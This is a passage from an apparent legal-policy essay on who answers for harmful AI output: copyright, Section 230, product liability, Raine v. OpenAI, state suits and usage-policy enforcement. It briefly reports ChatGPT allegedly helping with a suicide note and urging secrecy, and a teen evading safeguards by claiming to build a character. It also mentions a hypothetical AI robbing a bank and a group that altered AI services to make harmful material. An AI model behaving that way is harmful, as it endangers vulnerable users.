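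Midjourney's terms require users not to infringe anyone's rights. The company says it can't know whether a picture infringes until a copyright owner complains and explains how someone has used it, because fan art and satire may be lawful. That is a reasonable point about borderline pictures. But if Midjourney did the copying, its subscribers' promise not to infringe is no defence. The studios also say that Midjourney could have prevented some of the infringement. It admits limiting violence and nudity, and they say it refused to animate some pictures of their characters for about two months, then removed the restriction.

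On 21 July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, relying on the *Cox* ruling that a supplier must have intended the infringement to be liable. According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios replied that their complaints repeatedly alleged intent and that Midjourney had ignored vicarious liability. Midjourney answered that none of the allegations amounted to clear and affirmative encouragement. Judge Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

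Winning that motion completely would still leave the direct claim. *Cox* concerns liability for what other people do, so it protects an AI company only if the user is the one who infringes. Whether an output is the user's act or the company's therefore matters much more to both sides after *Cox*.

The studios have also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that advertised its Hailuo AI video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". The ruling in that case, one of the early ones after *Cox*, kept both possibilities open. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that on 22 May a federal judge in California found it plausible that Hailuo's near-perfect likenesses were both direct and secondary infringement. The judge did not have to choose between the two theories, and the studios still have to prove their case.

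### Section 230

For many wrongs other than copyright infringement, American companies can try a different defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author of the post but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists three conditions for this protection. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and the information must come from "another information content provider". AI companies have trouble with the last condition because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a content provider, so a user and a company can both be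 content providers for the same text. A developer can't satisfy the condition merely by showing that the user contributed to the output.

Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, says it doesn't cover AI output, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Gorsuch made a similar remark at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. The best argument that it does cover AI output is that a model only rearranges words other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies, following the law professor Eugene Volokh, that human writers also rearrange words they have encountered and are still liable for libel. If a false accusation didn't exist until a chatbot produced it, no other person can have provided it.

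Judges have mostly dealt with less clear cases. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that X kept its Section 230 protection in *Ryan v. X Corp.* when it used AI to moderate posts, while judges in the same court doubted that the protection covered AI that rewrote advertisements. In one of the advertising cases, *Bouck v. Meta*, the judge rejected the defence in March 2026 because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the wording. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the plaintiffs lost anyway because federal securities law overrode their claim. Under these rulings, a company is probably protected when it sorts or removes other people's words but may not be when its software adds to them.

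### What came from the prompt

The rulings suggest asking how much of what makes an output harmful came from the prompt and how much from the model, a test that also makes moral sense. The two comparisons from the start of this section help answer that question. The harm probably came from the user if most models would have produced it from the same prompt, and from the developer if most people asking similar questions would have got it from that model.

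Suppose a man pastes a letter falsely accusing a colleague of theft into a chatbot and asks it to improve the grammar. The libel is his, because he wrote the accusation that makes the letter harmful and the chatbot only corrected the punctuation. But if the edited letter also says that she lost her last job for stealing, which he never mentioned, the model added that claim. If he notices it and sends the letter anyway, he has adopted it, and both he and the developer are responsible for it.

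Suppose a woman asks a chatbot who her new landlord is, and it falsely replies that he has been to prison for fraud. She supplied a name and nothing harmful. The false statement is the developer's, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misprint that turns a witness into a suspect. This is true even if nobody at either company knew about the error. Their ignorance affects how much blame they deserve, but it doesn't make the false statement the woman's act.

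Many requests fall between these two, in that the user chooses the harm and the model provides something essential to it. Someone who asks for a review saying that his dentist drinks at work supplies the accusation, and the model may add convincing incidents. Someone who asks for a picture of Chewbacca supplies the name, and the model supplies the face and fur. A boy who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude supplies her identity and the purpose, and the model supplies the body.

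The user wanted the harmful picture and the developer didn't, so the user is fully responsible for choosing it. But responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so the user's choice doesn't reduce the developer's contribution. Similarly, a ghostwriter who invents incidents for a libellous article can't disown them just because the client asked for something nasty. Unlike the developer, a ghostwriter knows what he is writing, but that difference affects blame more than authorship.

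Some harms also depend on what the user does afterwards. A phishing email hurts nobody until someone sends it, whereas a false answer about a publisher harms the publisher when people read it. Premise (2) is therefore strongest when the output is a tool for a further act. In the voice-cloning case, the company's software contributed to the fraud by imitating the voice, but the lie was entirely the fraudster's, so the premise is roughly true. The company's responsibility there depends on whether it should have made the fraud so easy.

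The premise that the output is the user's act is weakest for AI agents that choose their own methods. In Carro and Lagnado's story about an AI that robbed a bank to make money, the user set a lawful goal and the system chose the robbery.

### Models that other people run

When people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, the developer has finished choosing the data, training the model and publishing it before any harm occurs. Smith accepted that Stability had less control over people who downloaded Stable Diffusion than over customers of its hosted services, because downloaders could modify the code and train the model further on their own data. She still held Stability responsible for watermarks from the later versions it had trained itself, because their cause was in the parameters that everyone downloaded.

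The same test applies, but more people may be involved. If someone trains a downloaded model on hundreds of photographs of an actress and shares the result, the likeness comes from that person, not the original developer, but if the unmodified model already produces her face on request, it comes from the developer. A developer who publishes a model without filters can't filter its outputs later, but that doesn't change where the content came from.

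It is less clear how to treat a business that runs somebody else's open-weight model. In the GEMA case, OpenAI had both chosen the training data and operated the system, and the judges relied on both facts. A bank that runs a downloaded model in its own chatbot only operates the system. The bank chose the model, wrote the hidden instructions and put the answer in front of the customer, so it would be odd to treat it as a bystander when the answer is libelous. But it can't inspect the developer's training data, and it may have had no way of predicting that answer.

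The Munich ruling could also make developers of open-weight models liable before anyone uses the models. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the judges treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics ChatGPT displayed as copies. If higher courts agree, a developer whose open-weight model has memorised a song has made a copy before anyone downloads the model, whatever its licence forbids users to do.

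## Foreseeable misuse and the duty to design against it

Premise (4) of the argument for shifting responsibility is that a developer does what it reasonably owes when it forbids a harmful use. The chemical company that accepted a ticked box as proof of farm use had a rule of sorts and was still to blame, which is a reason to doubt this premise. How much more than a rule a company owes is harder to say. Product liability law is useful here because manufacturers have always had customers who ignore the instructions, and judges have had to decide when the manufacturer should have planned for them.

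### The tyre with a warning label

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular item, while a design defect is a fault in the plan and so affects every item. A failure to warn is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced the danger. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.

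The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) is a leading case on warnings and design. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and injured him. A red and yellow label on the tyre, with a drawing of a worker thrown into the air, warned users never to do this, to use a mounting machine or a safety cage, and not to lean over the tyre. Martinez followed none of these instructions. He had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he thought the sizes matched, and his employer had no working mounting machine.

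Martinez sued over the tyre's bead, the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim, not over the label. Goodrich made the bead from spliced wire, which tended to snap at the splice when a tyre didn't seat properly, as a competitor had pointed out in a 1955 patent application. Goodyear was using a stronger single-strand wire in some tyres by 1977. Goodrich adopted it for some of its own in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez. The jury held Goodrich wholly responsible.

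Goodrich replied that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label. It relied on a comment in the Institute's older Restatement, from 1965. Under that comment, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. This reasoning is very close to premise (4).

The newer Restatement rejects that comment. If a company can reasonably design a danger out of its product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The Restatement explains that a warning may not reach people, and that they may not pay attention to it or care enough to obey it. In its example, a worker slips while jumping onto a moving garbage truck and loses a foot in the machinery, despite a warning beside it in large red letters. A guard might have saved his foot, while the warning could not have kept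 him from slipping.

The Texas court adopted the newer rule, but a jury can still weigh a warning label along with the cost and usefulness of the safer design. The dissenting judges would have let Goodrich win on the label alone, since it was clear and few accidents had been reported with tyres that carried it. The majority thought these points might have persuaded many juries but didn't settle the matter. Other courts don't have to agree, and *Remove Child Before Washing*, a law journal article about warnings and dangerous designs, describes an "obvious conflict" between the old comment and the new one.

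### How far a usage policy is like a warning

A usage policy is most like a warning when the user means well. The man who cloned his brother's voice for a birthday message would have learned from the policy that he needed consent. Even for people like him, a policy is a poor warning, because a list of forbidden uses doesn't explain what the product might do. The OpenAI policy that took effect in October 2025 barred promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm. A parent who read it would learn that a child must not use ChatGPT for these purposes, but not that ChatGPT might comply if the child tried.

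Florida made a similar complaint when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. Florida also points out that people can talk to ChatGPT without an account, so they can start before being shown the terms.

The comparison fails when the misuse is deliberate, which weakens the company's case. Martinez had every reason to obey the label, because he was the one standing over the tyre. The fraudster who cloned the young man's voice had no such reason, since he made his money by breaking the rule. The drafters' doubt about whether readers are motivated to follow warnings applies fully to him. A warning must also reach the person in danger, and nobody showed the grandmother the voice-cloning company's policy. If a warning can't replace a safe design even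 for people who want to be safe, a prohibition is even less able to replace one for people intent on fraud.

A policy does have one advantage over a label, because the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. How much this helps depends on how often the company does so.

Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, mainly covers injuries and property damage. The grandmother lost only money, so her claim would still be for negligence. American courts are also still working out when software counts as a product. But the reason for preferring a safe design to a warning, that people don't reliably follow instructions, applies to software as well as tyres.

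### When misuse is a defence

According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, people can't recover compensation for injuries caused by misusing a product in a way the seller couldn't foresee.

California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, has standard jury instructions on product misuse. The injured person must first show that they were using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* explains. For misuse to count as the sole cause of the harm, the defendant must prove that it was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", according to the instruction quoted in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*. Even foreseeable misuse can reduce what the injured person recovers, because the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict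 Liability* lets jurors assign them a share of the fault if their misuse was a substantial factor in the injury.

A similar limit applies when a third party commits the misuse. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant who blames a third party's later misconduct must prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would consider that conduct highly unusual or extraordinary. Using a grandson's cloned voice to defraud his grandmother is a serious crime, but it isn't an extraordinary use of a voice-cloning service. The company might have a better defence if a user cloned a dog handler's voice and used it to set a guard dog on someone.

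A company's usage policy can therefore weaken its defense. To escape liability completely, it has to show that the misuse was unforeseeable, and the policy is often the best evidence that the company foresaw it. The policy may still help show that the user was partly at fault, which would reduce what an injured user recovers, but it gives the company no argument that the grandmother was at fault.

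### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has used this defence in the case of Adam Raine, a California high school student. He began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, later told it about his suicidal thoughts, and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's lawyers called Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They say ChatGPT offered to help with a suicide note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued.

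Unlike Texas in Martinez's case, California doesn't require the family to prove that a safer design was available. They can argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. But evidence of a safer design would still help them if jurors have to weigh the risks of OpenAI's design against its benefits. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family argues that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI had a safer design, so it would be hard to call one impractical.

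In its answer on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and argued that if anything could be called a cause, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News story, OpenAI relied on terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited everyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also cited the clause in which users accept that they use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". Separately, it argued that Section 230 barred the claims.

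"Unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with a rule that mentions suicide by name, although it would be unfair to make too much of one word, since defendants often list every defence they might need. OpenAI also had a rule against bypassing its safeguards, which weakens any argument that it foresaw the subject but not that a user would get around them. Adam's parents say he did so by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". A careful designer would expect teenagers to try this.

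OpenAI has better arguments than its terms. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. Unlike a clause he may never have read, these messages reached him when he was in danger, and they are evidence that OpenAI took some care. But they also suggest that ChatGPT could recognise the danger and that telling him to seek help was not working. Because the messages are warnings, OpenAI faces the same question as Goodrich, which is whether it could reasonably have done something safer, such as ending those conversations or alerting a parent.

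After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls that include alerts when ChatGPT detects possible distress in a teenager. This suggests that such controls were possible earlier. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had been careless, and judges often keep jurors from treating later improvements as proof of carelessness. But a chatbot that shut down whenever someone mentioned suicide would fail to help people who might have taken its advice to call somebody.

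OpenAI also says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told ChatGPT people ignored his cries for help. If this is true, it is relevant to how much difference ChatGPT made, and a jury should hear it. It would be just as relevant if OpenAI had never written a usage policy. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family's complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal.

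Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". This is a fair reply to OpenAI's argument about its terms, because a company can reasonably object when someone breaks into its product but has much less reason to object when the product fulfills a forbidden request.

Many similar cases have followed. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts, and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, 2026). A state case concerns his mother's death.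 Her position is more like the grandmother's, because the complaint is about the consequences of someone else's conversations. Both rulings were procedural, and neither judge considered whether a user's breach of the terms excuses the company.

### What the states say OpenAI owed

Florida accuses OpenAI and Altman of negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other things. It argues that OpenAI had a duty to take "all reasonable precautions" to make ChatGPT safe and to warn about the dangers of unintended uses. It would judge the design by what an ordinary consumer expects when using ChatGPT as intended or "in a manner reasonably foreseen". If a court accepts these arguments, forbidding a use won't settle whether OpenAI is liable, because companies can foresee many of the uses they forbid.

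Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that the company foresaw misuse. The report acknowledged that the model might advise people on committing crimes if given unsafe input. This is strong evidence, but if candid reports are mainly useful to people suing the company, its lawyers will want less candid ones.

Florida's account of the alternative is weaker. Florida says OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" it describes, listened to its scientists and done more testing. The first suggestion only restates the complaint, and the others concern how OpenAI should have worked, not what it should have built. Martinez's expert named the type and thickness of the wire, and the Raine family's point about blocking technology is much closer to that standard. In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026,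 *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly allege OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that some safeguards are easy to get around and that OpenAI released new models without enough testing. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. California sued in November, also accusing OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety, and of developing models that could endanger the public (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

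On this approach, a company must not promise more safety than its product provides. A usage policy is no defense against a charge of deception, because the deception would have happened before any misuse. Florida quotes OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". A parent who believed this had less reason to worry about what the terms forbade. But a duty of honesty does not cover a company that sells a dangerous chatbot and admits the danger. To hold that company responsible, the states would need their claims about design.

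### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and judges must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account. Under the Directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the foreseeable behaviour of children or of a worker who loses concentration. The preamble also states that warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

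Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. A clause such as "at your sole risk" wouldn't bind even a user who accepted it, whereas in the United States a disclaimer may. A company also can't pay less because a third party's act contributed to the harm, though it can try to recover money from that third party. The injured person's own fault may reduce or remove the company's liability. These rules come close to contradicting premise (5), the idea that the developer doesn't answer for what the user answers for.

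The Directive would do little for a European grandmother, however, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial loss. It is also unclear whether fraud counts as foreseeable use, since the preamble's examples involve careless or young people rather than criminals. The parents of a boy like Adam Raine would be in a stronger position. The classmate in the fake nude might be too, if she suffered a recognised psychological injury and the court accepted that schoolchildren foreseeably misuse image generators.

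### Counting the cost of a consent check

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula that can be used to decide how much a company must do about misuse it can foresee. A person is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which the probability falls. The Texas judges in the tyre case used a similar test, which required Martinez to show that the safety benefits of the better wire would foreseeably outweigh its disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness.

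Suppose that the voice-cloning service makes 100,000 clones a month, and that fraudsters use 100 of them to steal $5,000 each. (All the numbers here are invented.) The company could require the person whose voice it is to read out a random sentence, which software would compare with the uploaded recording. If this check cost $0.50 per clone and stopped half of the frauds, it would cost $50,000 a month and prevent $250,000 in losses, five times its cost.

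On these numbers the company should introduce the check, and its usage policy doesn't change that. The 100 frauds are the ones that happen despite the policy. Any frauds the policy deterred are already excluded from that total, so the company can't count them again as a reason not to do more.

But the check will also stop some honest people. A woman making a family film may want her late father's voice, and a man who has lost his own voice to illness may have only old recordings of it. If a clone is worth $20 to each honest customer the company turns away, the monthly result depends on how many there are:

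| Honest customers turned away | Value they lose | Total cost, with the checks | Fraud prevented | Is the check worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| 2,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Break-even |
| 15,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 | No |

The check is worth having as long as h × v is less than $2, where h is the share of customers it turns away and v is what a clone is worth to each of them. If a clone is worth $100 to them, the check is worth having only if it turns away fewer than 2% of customers.

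A company that reached this point could still look for a better check. If staff reviewed the 10,000 rejected customers by hand for $5 each and let through all the honest ones but none of the fraudsters, the total cost would fall from $250,000 to $100,000. The company might also object that blocked fraudsters will go to a rival. If half of them do, the check prevents $125,000 of fraud instead of $250,000, which is still more than the $50,000 it costs when it turns away no honest customers.

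The formula counts every dollar equally, whoever loses it. That seems too generous to the company, because its customers benefit from the service, while the grandmother gets nothing and never agreed to the risk. Most people would probably accept a check that cost customers somewhat more than it saved victims, but they would still want a limit on that cost, because the man who has lost his voice has done nothing wrong either.

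Only the company can do this calculation properly, because it knows how many clones it makes and can find out how often people complain. If it has never tried to count the frauds, it can't show that the check was too expensive. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a classic argument by Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court that manufacturers should bear the cost of defective products, partly because they can anticipate and guard against dangers that the public can't.

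### When a prohibition may be enough

Makers of general-purpose tools face too many possible misuses to design against them all. A voice-cloning service has a few obvious ones, whereas a chatbot can help with any crime that involves writing. But their duty is only to adopt reasonable safeguards, so they can start with the gravest and most common misuses and those that are easiest to prevent.

Some misuses may have no reasonable safeguard. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a note reminding a customer that an invoice is due, and sends it with his own bank details. Honest businesses ask for the same note every day, so the request doesn't reveal the fraud. Even the newer Restatement says that adequate warnings will normally be sufficient when a company can't reasonably design a danger out. Premise (4) is roughly true in a case like this, because the company could do little except forbid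 fraud and act on complaints.

OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. What OpenAI knew about him affects whether it should have alerted anyone, but not its duty as a designer, because a company can plan for the possibility of violent users without knowing who they are. Similarly, Goodrich knew nothing about Martinez but knew that people put tyres on the wrong rims.

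Another objection is that holding developers responsible could deprive people of useful help. If every conversation about suicide could lead to a lawsuit, companies might train chatbots to avoid the subject and give a frightened teenager only a phone number. The cost-benefit test counts this loss, but companies may not. A company earns only a small fee from a helpful conversation and could owe millions for a harmful one, so it has a reason to be more cautious than the test requires. A company that is never liable has a reason to be less cautious than the test requires, because other people bear the harm. The objection is a good argument for limiting damages or setting clear safety standards that companies can meet, but it doesn't show that a company that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard is blameless.

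The last objection concerns freedom. Ausness (2014) argues in *Danger Is My Business* that personal autonomy sometimes outweighs safety, because people have a right to take risks and buy dangerous products, and the public benefits from being able to choose cheaper, less safe ones. An adult novelist may want a chatbot that discusses murder without lecturing her, and she can reasonably accept that it will sometimes disturb her. In such cases "at your sole risk" makes moral sense, provided that she knows the risk. The eight states mention poor tax advice among the harms, but an adult who relied on a chatbot for his tax return after a clear warning about errors would have only a weak complaint. His complaint would be stronger if the chatbot had been advertised as reliable.

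The argument doesn't apply to the grandmother, who took no risk, or to Adam Raine, who was 16. The hardest case is an adult in a suicidal crisis. He is entitled to make his own decisions, and treating every sad adult as a patient would be insulting, but the crisis may be distorting the judgment that the company is supposed to respect. If he would be grateful a month later that the chatbot had stopped and urged him to call a friend, it's hard to see how stopping wronged him.

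## Whether a usage policy can be enforced

Unlike a tyre maker that puts a warning label on its product, an AI company can close a user's account. This does little to enforce a usage policy if the company rarely notices misuse or if a banned user can open another account the same day.

A company can warn a user who breaks its policy or, more severely, limit, suspend or close the account. If the account belongs to a business that has built the model into its own product, closing it cuts off everybody who uses the product. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes one such case from January 2024. A group supporting Dean Phillips, who was running for US president, had used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot that imitated him in conversations with voters, and OpenAI banned the developer's account. The policy was easy to enforce in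 this case because the chatbot was public and depended on a single account.

The developer of an open-weight model can tell a user that the licence has ended, but it has no account to close, and the downloaded copy will keep working. Any company can also sue for damages or for an injunction, which is a court order to stop.

### Why a lawsuit might fail

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that a company could rely on winning such a lawsuit. They start with copyright, because ordinary software licences depend on it. A copyright licence gives someone permission to do what would otherwise infringe. If the company has no copyright, nobody needs its permission, so breaking the licence's conditions is not infringement.

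They think developers probably have no copyright in a model's parameters or its output. The parameters are numbers that determine how a computer turns an input into an output, so a court could regard them as purely functional, and copyright doesn't protect functional things. Companies generally claim no ownership of the output, and under current American law they probably couldn't own it anyway.

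A company can still argue that the user broke a contract, since people can make binding promises about things that nobody owns. Henderson and Lemley see several obstacles here:

- A court may not accept that the user ever agreed to the terms.
- Federal copyright law overrides some contract claims, and courts in parts of the United States won't enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright leaves free.
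- If a user posts a chatbot's answers online, a stranger who copies them has promised the company nothing.
- Competition law may defeat terms that stop people from building rival models.

They also considered other laws, including the main federal statute against computer hacking, and concluded that these would help developers only a little.

The second and fourth obstacles are most serious for rules such as OpenAI's ban on using its output to train a competing model. They matter less for a rule against cloning people's voices without consent, because that rule concerns what the user does to somebody else. The company's bigger problem in enforcing it would be damages. Courts normally compensate a suing party for its own loss, and the fraud in the invented case cost the grandmother $9,000 and the company almost nothing.

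When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. The most any had done was suspend accounts. The licence for Stable Diffusion forbids using it to harass others, yet people regularly alter openly available image generators to make fake nudes, and no developer had sued them. Some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, so cost doesn't explain this. Meta did send copyright notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

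Henderson and Lemley dislike the way companies create legal duties by posting text on a web page, and they worry about the effect on research. When researchers were testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone's infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It removed the line after the researchers objected. But Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that developers with unenforceable terms have fewer ways to stop people who do real harm. They propose that legislators, not companies, decide which uses of AI to forbid.

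For fraud and fake nudes, this seems right. A statute binds people who never accepted a usage policy, and a public prosecutor can enforce it whether or not the developer acts. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make fake nudes. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the models' licences didn't matter. But developers can change their own rules faster, and a legislature may take years to notice a new kind of misuse.

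### Two tests since then

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has since gone to court over misuse. Its *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, published when a court unsealed the case in January 2025, described a group that had collected customers' login details from public websites and used them to get into AI services. The group altered what the services would do and resold the access with instructions for making harmful material. Microsoft said that this broke both American law and its acceptable-use policy. The next month, its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

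Microsoft has sued people who misused its AI service, but the lawsuit doesn't test whether a usage policy is enforceable. The amended complaint (Microsoft, 2025) accuses the defendants of using stolen credentials and custom software "to break into the computers" that ran the service, which would be wrong even if Microsoft had no policy. A fraudster who uses his own account to ask for scam messages hasn't broken into anything, so a company that sued him would have to rely much more on its terms.

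Anthropic's complaint involved a clearer breach of its terms. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), the company accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese developer, Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly did this to train their own models on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The companies were identifiable and had money, yet the response that Fortune (2026) reported was a call for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers. Suing a company in China is hard, and this is the kind of term that Henderson and Lemley thought least likely to survive in court.

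### Eleven million bans

Companies therefore enforce their policies mostly by closing accounts. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

Anthropic's ban totals don't show that misuse of Claude grew eightfold in half a year, because they also include bans for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from a country where it isn't available. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic also bans people under 18. The total could therefore include somebody in an unsupported country who only wanted help with homework. One person can also account for thousands of bans. In October 2026 OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to copy its models, according to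 The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

Users appealed 398,000 of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, and the company reversed 42,000 of them, or about 11%. In the second half of 2024 it had reversed only about 4% of appealed bans (Anthropic, 2025). If 11% of all the bans in the first half of 2026 were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly shut out 1.2 million accounts. The real figure is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and nobody appeals bans on batches of fake accounts. Still, stricter enforcement also shuts out some honest users.

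OpenAI (2025) says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts that broke its policies between February 2024 and October 2025, including networks used for scams, hacking and covert propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam operation in Cambodia whose members used ChatGPT to translate messages to their targets, invent dating profiles and forge documents such as passports. Some posed as police officers and demanded fines. OpenAI thinks the operation may have reached hundreds of people, and that some of the scammers may have been victims of trafficking themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes two propaganda campaigns, one of which Russian operatives ran through a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*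 (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local people wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing who employed them. Closing the ChatGPT accounts removed only one of the operation's tools.

Companies find these cases in several ways. Software compares uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of known images of child abuse, which produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Another 2,018 came from software that tries to recognise new images. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both the company's own detection and reports from users. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network only after a tip from WhatsApp, which suggests that its own monitoring had either missed the accounts or not connected them.

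None of these figures measures how much misuse the companies missed. If a company bans 1,000 fraudsters, there may have been 1,100 of them or 100,000. A rise in bans could result from more fraud, better detection or a stricter rule.

The cases that companies find may also be unlike the ones they miss. The Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT to draft staff announcements and keep records of workers' debts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes propagandists who had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports, including one on how to avoid detection by Facebook. People this careless are easier to identify than a careful fraudster who asks only for a polite reminder about an invoice, because that request contains almost no evidence of fraud.

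A company could estimate what share of misuse it detects by hiring testers to break the rules from ordinary accounts and counting how many it catches. If it caught 50 out of 200 testers, its detection rate would be roughly 25%, and 1,000 bans for fraud would then suggest about 4,000 fraudsters. This estimate would be rough because testers don't behave exactly like criminals, but it would be a much better measure of enforcement than the number of bans.

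### Ways around a ban

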